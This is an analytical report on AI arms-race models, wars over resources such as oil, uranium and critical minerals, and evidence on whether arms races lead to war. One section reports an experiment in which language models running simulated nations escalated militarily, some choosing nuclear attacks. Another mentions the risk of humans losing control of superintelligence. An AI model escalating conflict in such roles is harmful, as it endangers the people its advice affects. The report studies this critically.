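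Unequal states can reach a worse outcome. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard races, because racing raises the laggard's own chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". A leading country therefore has reason to worry about a rival with less to lose, even one that is well behind.

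The model understates what a state would give up by pausing. If both states pause, one of them still wins superintelligence safely, so the "moratorium" resembles a slow and careful race. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18 percent of the time. In the model, cutting safety enough to create a 1 percent risk also gives almost no advantage. The model therefore can't represent a government that expects to gain a lot of speed for a small risk, which is probably how many officials see their own position. There may also be a conflict of interest, since two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

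Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that even an enormous danger will not deter a race. In this model, whoever deploys AGI first pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and the leader gets its value *V*. Otherwise both sides suffer a loss *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

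Follower: −(1 − π)D

The loss *D* appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a government compares leading with following. The government therefore deploys as soon as *V* exceeds *I* ÷ *π*, regardless of *D*. With *I* = 1 and *π* = 0.5, that happens when *V* passes 2. If *D* is 20, however, deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 22. Tan calls the range between 2 and 22 the "suicide region", where governments deploy although they expect to lose by it. A larger *D* widens this region.

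The result gets worse if a government trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it estimates its own chance of success at 0.6 and the rival's at 0.5. With *D* = 20, deploying first seems to reduce its expected loss by 2, which is more than the investment cost. It would then deploy an AGI that was worth nothing, just to stop the rival from deploying first.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. The danger cancels out in the same way in the two payoff tables above. If the second country accelerates, the first gains 2 by accelerating too, whether the danger is 1 or 4. Tan also says this, explaining that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race starts, while this model describes a race already under way. Nuclear deterrence differs from both because a government that refrains from a first strike can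 expect to survive, so it has a stronger reason to wait if war would be more destructive.

A more flexible model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets two AI companies watch each other and change speed at any time. Each chooses how fast its AI advances, up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a slower fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety. The paper studies equilibria in which each company's choice depends only on the current state of play. If the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. At intermediate risk, the companies may either race or keep pace with safety. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium of this kind.

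Suppose racing together would make both companies' profits grow by 4 percent a year, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development. If getting ahead of safety research carries a constant risk, keeping pace with it is worth more to both companies than racing once that risk exceeds 2 percent a year. The risk restrains the companies because a leader that pauses lowers it, at least until its rival catches up, and the rival then has its own reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but governments care about more than profits, and the model leaves out military advantage.

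The effect of warnings about catastrophe therefore depends on whether one side's restraint can change what the other side does. If Beijing would deploy a dangerous system whatever Washington did, Tan's result applies and the warnings won't slow Washington down. If Beijing would also rather wait, the warnings can help both sides hold back.

### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), calculates how much safety the winner will give up. Several teams each have some capability and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

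A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The others' "enmity" determines how much they lose when a rival succeeds. At an enmity of 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Teams cut safety because a small cut can turn defeat into victory. Suppose that enmity is 1 and the leading team is 0.3 ahead in capability. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing just under 0.2. That carries a chance of disaster of just over 80 percent, but the second team accepts the risk because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader is safe from being overtaken only when it lowers its own level to 0.3, because the second team would then have to abandon safety altogether to draw level. At 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided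 by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Closely matched rivals are therefore the most dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a model by Stafford and colleagues that supports this conclusion. The model also suggests that investing in safety can raise the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

More information can also raise the risk. The table shows the probability of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2, which makes capability matter more than safety cuts.

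| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to consider the cases in which it would have won anyway, where cutting safety only adds danger. If it knows that it is weak, it has little to lose and cuts safety to improve its chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a narrow lead knows that it has to take the same risk to stay ahead.

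Armstrong and colleagues' result does not show that the United States and China should hide their progress from each other. Their model lets each team choose only once, so a team can use information only to adjust how much risk it takes. Fudenberg and Koh let companies respond to each other over time and find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. The real competition has lasted for years and both sides keep adjusting, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic. Armstrong and colleagues' result is still a warning about the final stretch, when a country may believe it has time for only one more decision.

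### Simulated nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. On each turn a nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals and disarmament to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

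Average military capacity rose with every model in every scenario, although disarmament was always available. Actions were scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. In the scenario without an incident, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. About 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear, and its output once included the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat rarely used nuclear weapons, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

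All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the experiment is now history and says little about current systems. It had other limits even then:

- The same model ran all eight nations in each simulation, so its habits met only themselves.
- The researchers gave some nations the goal of changing the world order, which built in conflict from the start.
- Actions took effect without delay, and the prompts may have influenced the results.
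- Most of the increases in escalation scores between the beginning and end of the simulations were not statistically significant.

Rising military capacity also doesn't show that the simulated nations were reacting to one another. Each might have armed itself even if the others had done nothing, which is the problem Smith found in Richardson's data. To show a reaction, the researchers would have had to hold some nations' arms constant and compare the results.

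*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests newer models on written dilemmas based on standard games. In one, the model advises the defence minister of a mid-sized state whose rival is also developing autonomous weapons, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate development and Claude Opus 4.5 to limit it. One example can't establish how either model usually behaves, but it shows that language models don't always recommend an arms race. Restraint isn't obviously the better advice, since a minister who limits development alone gets the worst outcome. Whether restraint prevents a race depends on whether the rival's adviser would also recommend it, which testing one model at a time can't show.

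### Which parameters an analyst can measure

Models help expose missing steps in an argument. Anyone who says that every response leads to a spiral is assuming that reactions outweigh costs, and anyone who says that fear of superintelligence will stop the race is assuming that each side expects the other to hold back. But the numbers have to come from elsewhere, and small errors in them matter a great deal near the line between a stable rivalry and a spiral. With a cost of 0.3 and a grievance of 1, a reaction of 0.28 gives a stable level of 50, while a reaction of 0.32 gives no stable level at all. No estimate of American or Chinese behaviour is nearly precise enough to distinguish these two cases.

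Some of the parameters are easier to estimate than others.

| Parameter | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Change in one country's spending after an unexpected jump in the other's | China publishes no total for military AI |
| Cost | Prices that armed forces pay before and after a restriction | Buyers switch suppliers and redesign products |
| Value of coming first | Months until a rival matches a new model, and what the leader does in that time | A commercial lead may have no military use |
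| Speed gained by cutting safety | Time that developers spend on testing before release | Developers rarely publish it |
| Time to detect acceleration | Gap between a company's first internal use of a model and its public release | Companies can keep internal models secret |
| Danger of AGI | Surveys of researchers | No past cases to check them against |
| Grievance | Opinion polls and official statements | Officials exaggerate for effect |

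AI researchers disagree about how great the danger is. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 of them in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The rest gave lower figures. If a game changes at a particular level of danger, its outcome can therefore depend on which estimate is used.

Reaction is the parameter most worth estimating, because without it there is no arms race. A natural experiment is under way. China's official defence budget had been growing at a steady rate before total American defence spending jumped in 2026, and American spending may jump again in 2027. If China's growth stays near 7 percent through 2028, its reaction to total American spending is probably weak or takes more than two years. If growth rises well above that, an analyst will still have to rule out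 other causes, such as tension with Japan or over Taiwan. Even a clear reaction would not show that war was coming, because Richardson's equations, unlike models of resource wars, do not include a decision to use force.

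## Judging whether competition for resources leads to war

A government that lacks a material can usually buy it, find a substitute or do without, and all of these tend to be cheaper than an invasion. A theory of resource wars has to explain why a government would invade instead.

### Growth, fear and price

In *Nations in conflict*, the political scientists Nazli Choucri and Robert North (1975) trace war to growth within states. As a state's population grows and its technology advances, it needs more resources than it has at home, so it expands abroad through trade, colonies or military force. They called this tendency "lateral pressure". In their account, expanding states sooner or later run into each other and their interests collide, leading to military competition, rival alliances and a spiral that "almost inevitably, results in war".

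Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence on trade raises the risk of war when leaders expect the trade to be cut off. A state that depends on imports has a lot to lose from war as long as it expects the trade to continue. If it expects an embargo, the same dependence gives it a reason to fight while it still can.

Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues (2011), in *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars*, treat invasion as an alternative to paying the import bill. One country owns a finite stock of a resource. The other buys from it every year, but can also arm and invade, in which case it captures part of the stock and destroys the rest. The result depends on the elasticity of demand, σ, which is roughly the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. In the simplest version, where a well-armed invader captures everything,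 its gain from war is

total future import bill − cost of arming

The bill is proportional to e^(1 − 1/σ), where *e* is the remaining stock.

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the cost of future imports doubles every time the stock halves. If those imports would cost 100 today and arming would cost 300, buying is cheaper now, but invading becomes cheaper once less than a third of today's stock remains. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5 and the cost of future imports falls as the stock runs down, so if invading costs more than buying today, it always will. Estimates for oil put σ between 0.01 and 0.1 in the short run and below 1 even in the long run.

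Competition among sellers makes war more likely in this model. Companies that expect an invasion next year sell everything they can this year. The invader knows that nothing will be left, so it attacks earlier, and the companies respond by selling even sooner. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "unraveling of peace". If there are limits on how fast companies can extract the resource, war comes later but still happens.

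A government that controls its country's resource exports can sometimes prevent war by selling more slowly and offering the buyer better terms. But it can't commit to keeping those terms, so the buyer has to stay armed every year to enforce them. The seller indirectly pays for those arms, and if they cost enough, war can break out where free trade would have prevented it.

| Explanation | What makes a state fight | What it implies for AI minerals |
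|---|---|---|
| Lateral pressure | Growth beyond what its own resources can support | AI powers collide over mines in other countries as they build more data centres |
| Trade expectations | Fear of losing supplies it depends on | Danger rises with new export controls and falls with credible supply agreements |
| Resource-war model | Seizing the resource costs less than continuing to buy it | Little danger while the metals are cheap and the ore is plentiful |

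### Growth and war before 1914

Choucri and North tested their theory on the great powers from 1870 to 1914 with simultaneous equations, in which the result of one equation, such as a country's expansion, helps determine the result of another, such as its military spending. Their study shows how growth could have led to war, but the period is an awkward test because it ends in a war that involved all the major European powers, so almost anything that rose during it will look like a cause.

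Pearson, Rudd and Baumann (1978), in *Critical Analysis of Two System Level Approaches to the Study of War*, tested a simplified version of the theory on ten Asian states from 1950 to 1970, including the Soviet Union, China, India and Nepal. They multiplied each state's population, energy use and number of military personnel together, then divided by its land area. States averaged 64,797 in years when they had a military clash inside the region, four times the average of 16,161 for states at peace.

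Much of this seemingly strong support may reflect the size of states' armies rather than their demand for resources. When Pearson and colleagues examined changes from one year to the next, changes in military personnel explained about 6 percent of the variation in disputes, and changes in the demand for resources explained less than 1 percent. It is unsurprising that states with large armies got into more disputes. The sample was also small, with only ten observations of states in regional clashes.

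Economic growth doesn't automatically lead to military spending. RAND's *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* compared five great powers between 1870 and 1939 and concluded that perceived foreign threats may have been the most important reason for increases in military spending. A growing Chinese navy could therefore reflect fear of other states as well as ambition.

Trade expectations fit the years before 1914 somewhat better, because they can explain a rapid change. Mulligan and Levy argue in *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914* that economic interdependence helped preserve peace among the powers but also created conditions that made a general war more likely after 1911. The amount of trade alone can't easily explain this.

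### Oil near borders

The best statistical evidence on resources and war concerns oil. In *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars*, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2013) reasoned that an army can more easily reach and hold an oil field near the border, so if states fight for oil, fields near a border should make conflict more likely than fields far away. They measured the distance from oil fields to the border for 606 pairs of countries that share a land or river border or lie within 400 miles of each other by sea, and compared these distances with records of hostilities from 1946 to 2001.

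| Oil in the pair | Chance of hostilities in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither country has oil | 3.1% |
| One country has oil, at the border | 11.6% |
| Both have oil, one at the border and one far away | 8.6% |
| Both have oil, at equal middle distances | 4.1% |

The effect fades quickly with distance from the border. The estimates imply a risk of about 5.8 percent if one country's nearest oil is 100 kilometres from the border, and about 3 percent, the same as with no oil, if it is 300 kilometres away.

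Comparing oil fields near the border with distant ones helps rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that wealth or military strength caused the fighting. If it did, distance wouldn't matter, because a state can buy weapons with oil money wherever the field is. The result also holds when the sample includes only oil discovered after the border was set. Countries with oil near the border are less likely to be the attacker, as one would expect if their neighbours want the oil.

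Caselli and colleagues mostly compare different pairs of countries, which is the main weakness of their study. Nigeria might get on worse with Cameroon than with Niger for reasons that have nothing to do with oil. When they compare each pair only with itself over time, most of the estimates keep their sign but are no longer statistically significant. Few pairs had an oil discovery close enough to the border to test the effect.

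"Hostilities" here also includes blockades, seizures and border clashes. The yearly risk of full-scale war is 0.4 percent on average and 2.6 percent when only one country has oil and that oil lies at the border. But 0.4 percent of the roughly 23,800 observations is only about 95, and a long war accounts for several of them, so a few wars in the Middle East could strongly influence the result.

Emily Meierding argues in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020) that states rarely fight major wars to get oil, because it is so hard to profit from oil seized by conquest. The invasion may wreck the wells, local people may sabotage what is left, other governments may punish the invader, and foreign companies may refuse to invest. Meierding accepts that countries have minor clashes over oil and that armies already at war target oil fields. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 comes closest to an exception, though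 in Meierding's account Saddam Hussein also feared that the United States was trying to remove him from power.

Meierding disagrees with Caselli and colleagues less than their titles suggest, because the risk of border clashes can be higher even when wars of conquest are very rare. Borders moved in only 0.4 percent of the observations, so most countries that fought near an oil field didn't gain it. Caselli and colleagues point out that leaders may still have expected to, since Saddam, for example, probably overestimated his chances of keeping Kuwait.

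The American capture of Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 offers evidence for both sides. The official case against Maduro was about drug trafficking, but Trump clearly had oil in mind too. He spoke openly about Venezuela's oil and wanted American companies to spend billions of dollars there. Within a week of the capture, the chief executive of ExxonMobil told him that the country was "uninvestable", an early example of the investment problem Meierding describes.

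The resource-war model has less systematic evidence behind it. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate it with ancient wars over Lebanese cedar and with the War of the Pacific, in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru from 1879 over deposits of nitrate and guano. Both were used as fertilisers. British farmers kept buying guano when its price rose, so demand was inelastic. Chile and Bolivia had agreed to share the revenue in 1866 and to regulate the industry together in 1872, but both agreements failed. After Chile won, nitrates provided 48 percent of its government revenue.

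This case fits well, but it was chosen for that reason. Its aftermath is also relevant to minerals. German chemists learned to make nitrogen compounds from air shortly before the First World War, and the deposits lost much of their value over the following decades. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their main results would need to be modified if the buyer could switch to another technology.

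### The oil embargo on Japan

Japan got about 80 percent of its oil from the United States in the late 1930s, while it was fighting a war of conquest in China. The United States restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, and on July 26 President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Many historians think that Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, but the officials who controlled the frozen funds did not release them. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also cut Japan off, so a partial restriction became a nearly complete embargo within weeks.

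Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years, and less if it fought. It could get more by leaving China, which its army refused to consider, or by seizing the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Its leaders expected the United States to intervene if Japan seized the fields, so they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor first, 134 days after the freeze.

Copeland's theory best explains the timing of Japan's attack. Japan had depended on American oil for years without attacking the United States, but in the summer of 1941 its prospects of getting more worsened. Japan was willing to pay, so price had little to do with it. *The challenge of Japan before World War II and after* (Choucri, Yamakage and North, 1992) links Japan's expansion to uneven growth in its population, technology and resources, which helps explain why it wanted an empire but not why it attacked that December.

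The embargo is only part of the explanation. It was a response to Japanese conquests, so Japan had partly brought the fear of being cut off on itself. The American Historical Association's *What Shall Be Done about Japan after Victory?* (1945) conceded that economic pressure was partly responsible for Japan's aggression, but pointed out that Japan's population problem was no worse than that of many other countries. Pearson and colleagues add that Roosevelt could have dropped his objections to Japan's policy in China, or Japan could have built its sphere of influence through trade. The embargo closed off the easier options and set a deadline, but decisions by both governments had led to that point.

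The conquest then worked out about as badly for Japan as one would expect from Meierding's argument. Japanese engineers got many of the Dutch wells working again, but American submarines sank the tankers. Japan imported about 37 million barrels of oil in 1940, but it never imported more than about 15 million in any year of the war.

### The attempt to corner uranium

In the 1940s, the United States and Britain tried to deny a rival the uranium needed for an atomic bomb. The richest known ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose owner had shipped more than 1,000 tons to New York in 1940. In June 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium and thorium around the world. A few months later, Belgium agreed to sell the Congo's output to the two countries.

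General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, reported in December 1945 that the trust controlled about 97 percent of the world's uranium production. He thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than four years after that report.

Groves had measured control of production from rich deposits, not control of all uranium, which is more common in the earth's crust than silver. Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in occupied Germany in 1945, and the Soviet government opened or expanded mines in Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Bulgaria and Central Asia. Much of the ore was too poor for a commercial buyer, but Stalin didn't need to make a profit and could use forced labour.

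The shortage did slow the Soviet project at first. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes uranium as one of its most serious early problems. The trust plausibly gained a year or so, much less than Groves had expected. The high share of production is also a poor guide to how long a denial will last. When the United States later offered its own prospectors guaranteed prices, they found so much uranium in the American West that the Congo's ore became far less important.

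Neither side went to war over uranium. The western allies bought theirs, and the Soviet Union found it in places it already controlled. Like Japan in 1941, the Soviet Union expected hostile governments to deny it a material it considered vital, but Japan's best alternative source was in another country's colony. An analyst who expects an embargo to cause a war should therefore ask where else the target could get the material.

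The Americans also destroyed a refinery. In March 1945, at Groves's request, more than 600 bombers attacked the Auer works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, which processed uranium for Germany. Germany was about to lose the war, and Groves wanted to keep the plant out of Soviet hands because it lay in the future Soviet zone.

### From oil fields to refineries

Gallium and rare earths have some of the features that make competition for oil dangerous. Demand for them is probably inelastic, because they make up so little of the price of the finished product. China supplies most of the refined metal, and its export licences give every foreign customer a reason to worry about future supply.

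But conquest would bring little gain. In the resource-war model, an invader gains at most the value of its future import bill. American imports of gallium and germanium came to about $81 million in 2025. At an interest rate of 5 percent, paying that sum every year forever has a present value of $1.6 billion (81 ÷ 0.05 = 1,620). A better measure of the harm from an embargo is the US Geological Survey's estimate of $3.4 billion a year in lost output. If new plants took ten years to replace the Chinese supply, the loss would have a present value of about $26 billion, or what the United States spends on defence in nine or ten days. There is also no particular reason to expect the import bill to rise, since the world is not running out of either metal.

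An invader would probably not get working refineries either. An oil field still holds its oil after the owner's engineers leave, but a gallium plant needs a steady flow of material from an aluminium refinery, along with chemicals, power and staff who know the process. The owner can also wreck the equipment before leaving. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, when demand is inelastic, peace lasts forever if the largest share of the resource an invader could capture is below a certain level. That share may be close to zero for refineries. It is higher for mines, but a captured mine doesn't help a country that can't refine the ore.

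Distance is another reason to doubt that the United States and China would go to war over resources. They don't share a border, and China's refineries are thousands of kilometres from American territory. The closest equivalent to an oil field near a border is Taiwan's chip industry, which lies across a narrow strait from mainland China. But an invader would have trouble running the chip factories without foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals, and China claimed the island long before the factories existed. If China attacks, chips are unlikely to be the main reason, though losing them would make the war much more damaging for everybody else.

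Unlike Japan in 1941, a country cut off from refined gallium also has a reason to wait, since its position should improve after the first year or so. Every month that Japan waited left it with less oil, so its military leaders wanted to strike quickly. The country that controls the chokepoint may want to act before its advantage shrinks, but it can do so with an embargo and doesn't need military force.

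This reasoning applies to seizing refineries in peacetime. Destroying them is much easier, as the raid on Oranienburg showed, and a government that wanted to slow a rival's weapons programme could do it with missiles, sabotage or a cyberattack. Once a war has started for another reason, refineries and the ships that carry their products become ordinary military targets.

Copeland's theory gives more reason for concern than the resource-war model, because leaders act on their fears rather than on the cost of imports. The low price of gallium would not reassure a general who believed that an embargo would ground the air force within months. A stockpile large enough to last until new plants open would relieve that fear.

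### Greenland, Ukraine and eastern Congo

Official statements show what governments want people to believe about their motives, which is not always true. These statements are most informative when an official admits something awkward or when officials give different reasons.

#### Greenland

American officials have given conflicting reasons for wanting Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out military or economic pressure to get it. Mike Waltz, his choice for national security adviser, said that month that the issue was critical minerals and natural resources, among other things. In December 2025 Trump said the United States needed the island for national security, not minerals. In January 2026 he linked the island to the Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. He also threatened eight European countries with tariffs that month, before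 saying at Davos that he would not use force.

Defence was the main official reason for the American demand to own Greenland. Officials cited minerals only some of the time and hardly mentioned AI. None of the theories explains the demand very well, because Denmark had not threatened to withhold anything, American companies could already apply for mining licences, and a 1951 treaty already allowed the United States to keep forces there.

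Greenland's rare-earth reserves, about 1.5 million tonnes, equal nearly four years of world mining at the 2025 rate. But no company was producing rare earths there when Trump made his threats, and owning Greenland would not fix the shortage of refining capacity outside China, where refineries already can't process all the ore being mined.

#### Ukraine

In the Oval Office with President Zelensky in February 2025, Trump said that the United States would use Ukrainian minerals for AI, weapons and the armed forces. But under the agreement that the two governments signed on April 30, Ukraine kept ownership of the deposits. The agreement created a joint investment fund, to which Ukraine contributes half of the state's revenue from new licences for 57 resources, including oil and gas. New mines take many years to open, so the agreement could do little for AI in the 2020s.

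Minerals don't explain why Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Vladimir Putin's stated reasons were NATO's expansion, the supposed protection of people in the Donbas and his view that Ukrainians and Russians are one people. Those statements were propaganda, but Russia's behaviour also fits poorly with a war for resources. Russia has huge mineral reserves, and many coal mines in the parts of the Donbas that its proxies took in 2014 later closed or flooded. Minerals became important when Ukraine used them to bargain with the United States, hoping that an American financial interest would bring American protection.

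Acemoglu and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement, in which the buyer leases the resource instead of invading. The owner might later break the lease, so the buyer may still need armed forces to protect it, though perhaps fewer than a war would require. In Ukraine, the main danger to the investment comes from a third country. The agreement gives Washington a reason to care about that danger but doesn't oblige it to send troops, although Zelensky had wanted a security guarantee.

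#### Eastern Congo

Minerals and fighting are most closely connected in eastern Congo. The rebel group M23 captured the mining area around Rubaya in April 2024 and the city of Goma in January 2025. Rubaya produces about 15 percent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in small capacitors for phones, servers and missiles. United Nations experts reported that M23 was collecting about $800,000 a month in taxes on the trade, that much of the ore went to Rwanda, and that Rwandan troops were fighting alongside the rebels. Rwanda denies supporting M23 and says it is defending itself against a hostile militia with roots in the 1994 genocide.

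Neither Rwanda nor M23 includes AI among its stated reasons. The United States has been more open about its interest in the minerals. When Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in Washington in June 2025, Trump said that the United States would get many of Congo's mineral rights. A partnership agreement in December gave American investors preferential access to some projects. M23 took another city, Uvira, within a week of the December signing.

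M23 earns about $10 million a year from the Rubaya mines, which is a lot of money for a rebel army, though it would matter little to a great power. Diggers there work largely by hand, traders can carry the ore out by road, and buyers abroad have trouble telling where it came from, so M23 could start earning almost as soon as it took the mines. Disputes over security, land and ethnicity caused wars in the region long before the rebels had this income, but the money helps pay for the current war. If demand for AI servers pushed up the price of tantalum, M23 could charge more for every truckload, even if no AI company or government wanted that to happen.

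## Judging what an AI arms race could lead to

### Do arms races end in war?

Wallace devised his spending test to find out whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 he examined 99 serious disputes between great powers. Of the 28 disputes in which both sides had been arming rapidly beforehand, 23 turned into wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

Other researchers could not reproduce this result. Miller (2025) summarizes the criticisms. Wallace never published his arms race measurements, and his index could count one country's build-up as a race. Most of the wars in his data came from the two world wars, which he split into pairs of countries, so a single war could count many times. One of the pairs was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over.

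In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983), Diehl recoded the disputes and found that only 25 percent of those that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that almost 77 percent of the wars had no such build-up before them. With 12 build-ups and 13 wars, the sample was too small to support firm conclusions. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tested several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. The link with war was positive and statistically significant each time, and leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. Miller's newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals show a similar link, though Miller is still adjusting the measure and warns against using it uncritically.

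| Study | Wars after a mutual build-up | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Miller's copy of Diehl's table seems to swap two cells, so the row for Diehl follows the percentages that Diehl reported.

An arms race is a sign of a higher risk of war, but it doesn't reliably predict one. In the two largest datasets, disputes were about three times as likely to become wars if both sides had been arming, but at least 70 percent of the disputes between arming states ended without war. In Miller's data, nine out of ten wars began without a mutual build-up.

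### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Arms races could look dangerous even if they didn't cause wars. Suppose that countries have 200 disputes over vital territory and 600 over lesser matters, and that 25 percent of the territorial disputes and 5 percent of the others become wars. The countries arm heavily before half of the territorial disputes and a tenth of the others, but arming has no effect on whether a dispute becomes a war. Then 28 of the 160 disputes that follow a build-up become wars (17.5 percent), compared with 52 of the other 640 (8.1 percent). Build-ups seem to double the risk, but the whole difference comes from what the countries were arguing about.

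History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* takes roughly the view that political conflicts both caused the last century's wars and drove its arms races. Governments may also arm because they already expect to fight. Any study that starts with disputes that occurred leaves out the ones that an arms race deterred.

Crescenzi and Diehl responded to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998) by calling for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. In 2012, Sample still found a link after separating disputes between established rivals from other disputes, though other researchers who took rivalry into account disagreed.

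In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) followed 161 countries over 75 years and compared each country with itself at different times, which removes the effect of permanent features such as a hostile neighbour. Higher military spending did not make conflict more likely in the next few years. Ten years after a 12 percent increase, conflict was 2 percent less likely, which would lower the average yearly chance of being in a conflict from 26 percent to about 25.5 percent. The risk fell by 3.6 percent in democracies but rose by 0.84 percent in autocracies.

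This supports deterrence only modestly, because most of the conflicts were civil wars and the study measures one country's spending rather than a race between two. Benmelech and Monteiro found no significant effect on direct conflict between pairs of countries. They found a reduction when they included indirect conflict, such as backing the other country's enemies, but that result is based on 61 conflicts. Higher spending was also associated with deadlier wars.

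None of these studies measures AI, so an analyst has to look at the specific ways an AI race could do harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) names three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races and the third is new. A war could start either through a deliberate attack or through a crisis that moves too fast.

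### Attacking before the rival gets ahead

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Hitler told his commanders in 1937 that Germany should go to war before about 1943 because its relative strength would decline after that. A government that expected a rival's AI to disarm or dominate it within a year would have a similar motive.

A rough formula shows what such a government has to believe. An attack seems worthwhile if

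*p* × *s* × *L* > *r* × *N*

- *p* is the chance that the rival will gain a decisive lead if nobody stops it.
- *s* is the chance that the attack prevents this.
- *L* is the loss from being dominated.
- *r* is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war.
- *N* is the loss from nuclear war.

Suppose the attack has an even chance of working and a 10 percent chance of causing a nuclear war. If the government considers domination half as bad as nuclear war, it has to put *p* above 40 percent. If it considers the two equally bad, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

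*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, tries to turn this motive into a source of stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state considering a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. It would not try, because it could not expect to succeed.

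The comparison with nuclear weapons is the weak part of the proposal. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everybody can see. A saboteur has to act before the rival finishes, guessing what is running inside a data centre, and the two governments may disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite two critiques from 2025: a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, and *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney.

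Sabotage might also delay a developer only briefly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer that loses half its chips can do as much with the remaining half in less than five months (ln 2 ÷ ln 6 = 0.39 years). Bombing a data center also wouldn't destroy what engineers know or copies of a model stored elsewhere.

The history of attacks on nuclear programmes is somewhat reassuring. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, after China had built the bomb, but neither went ahead.

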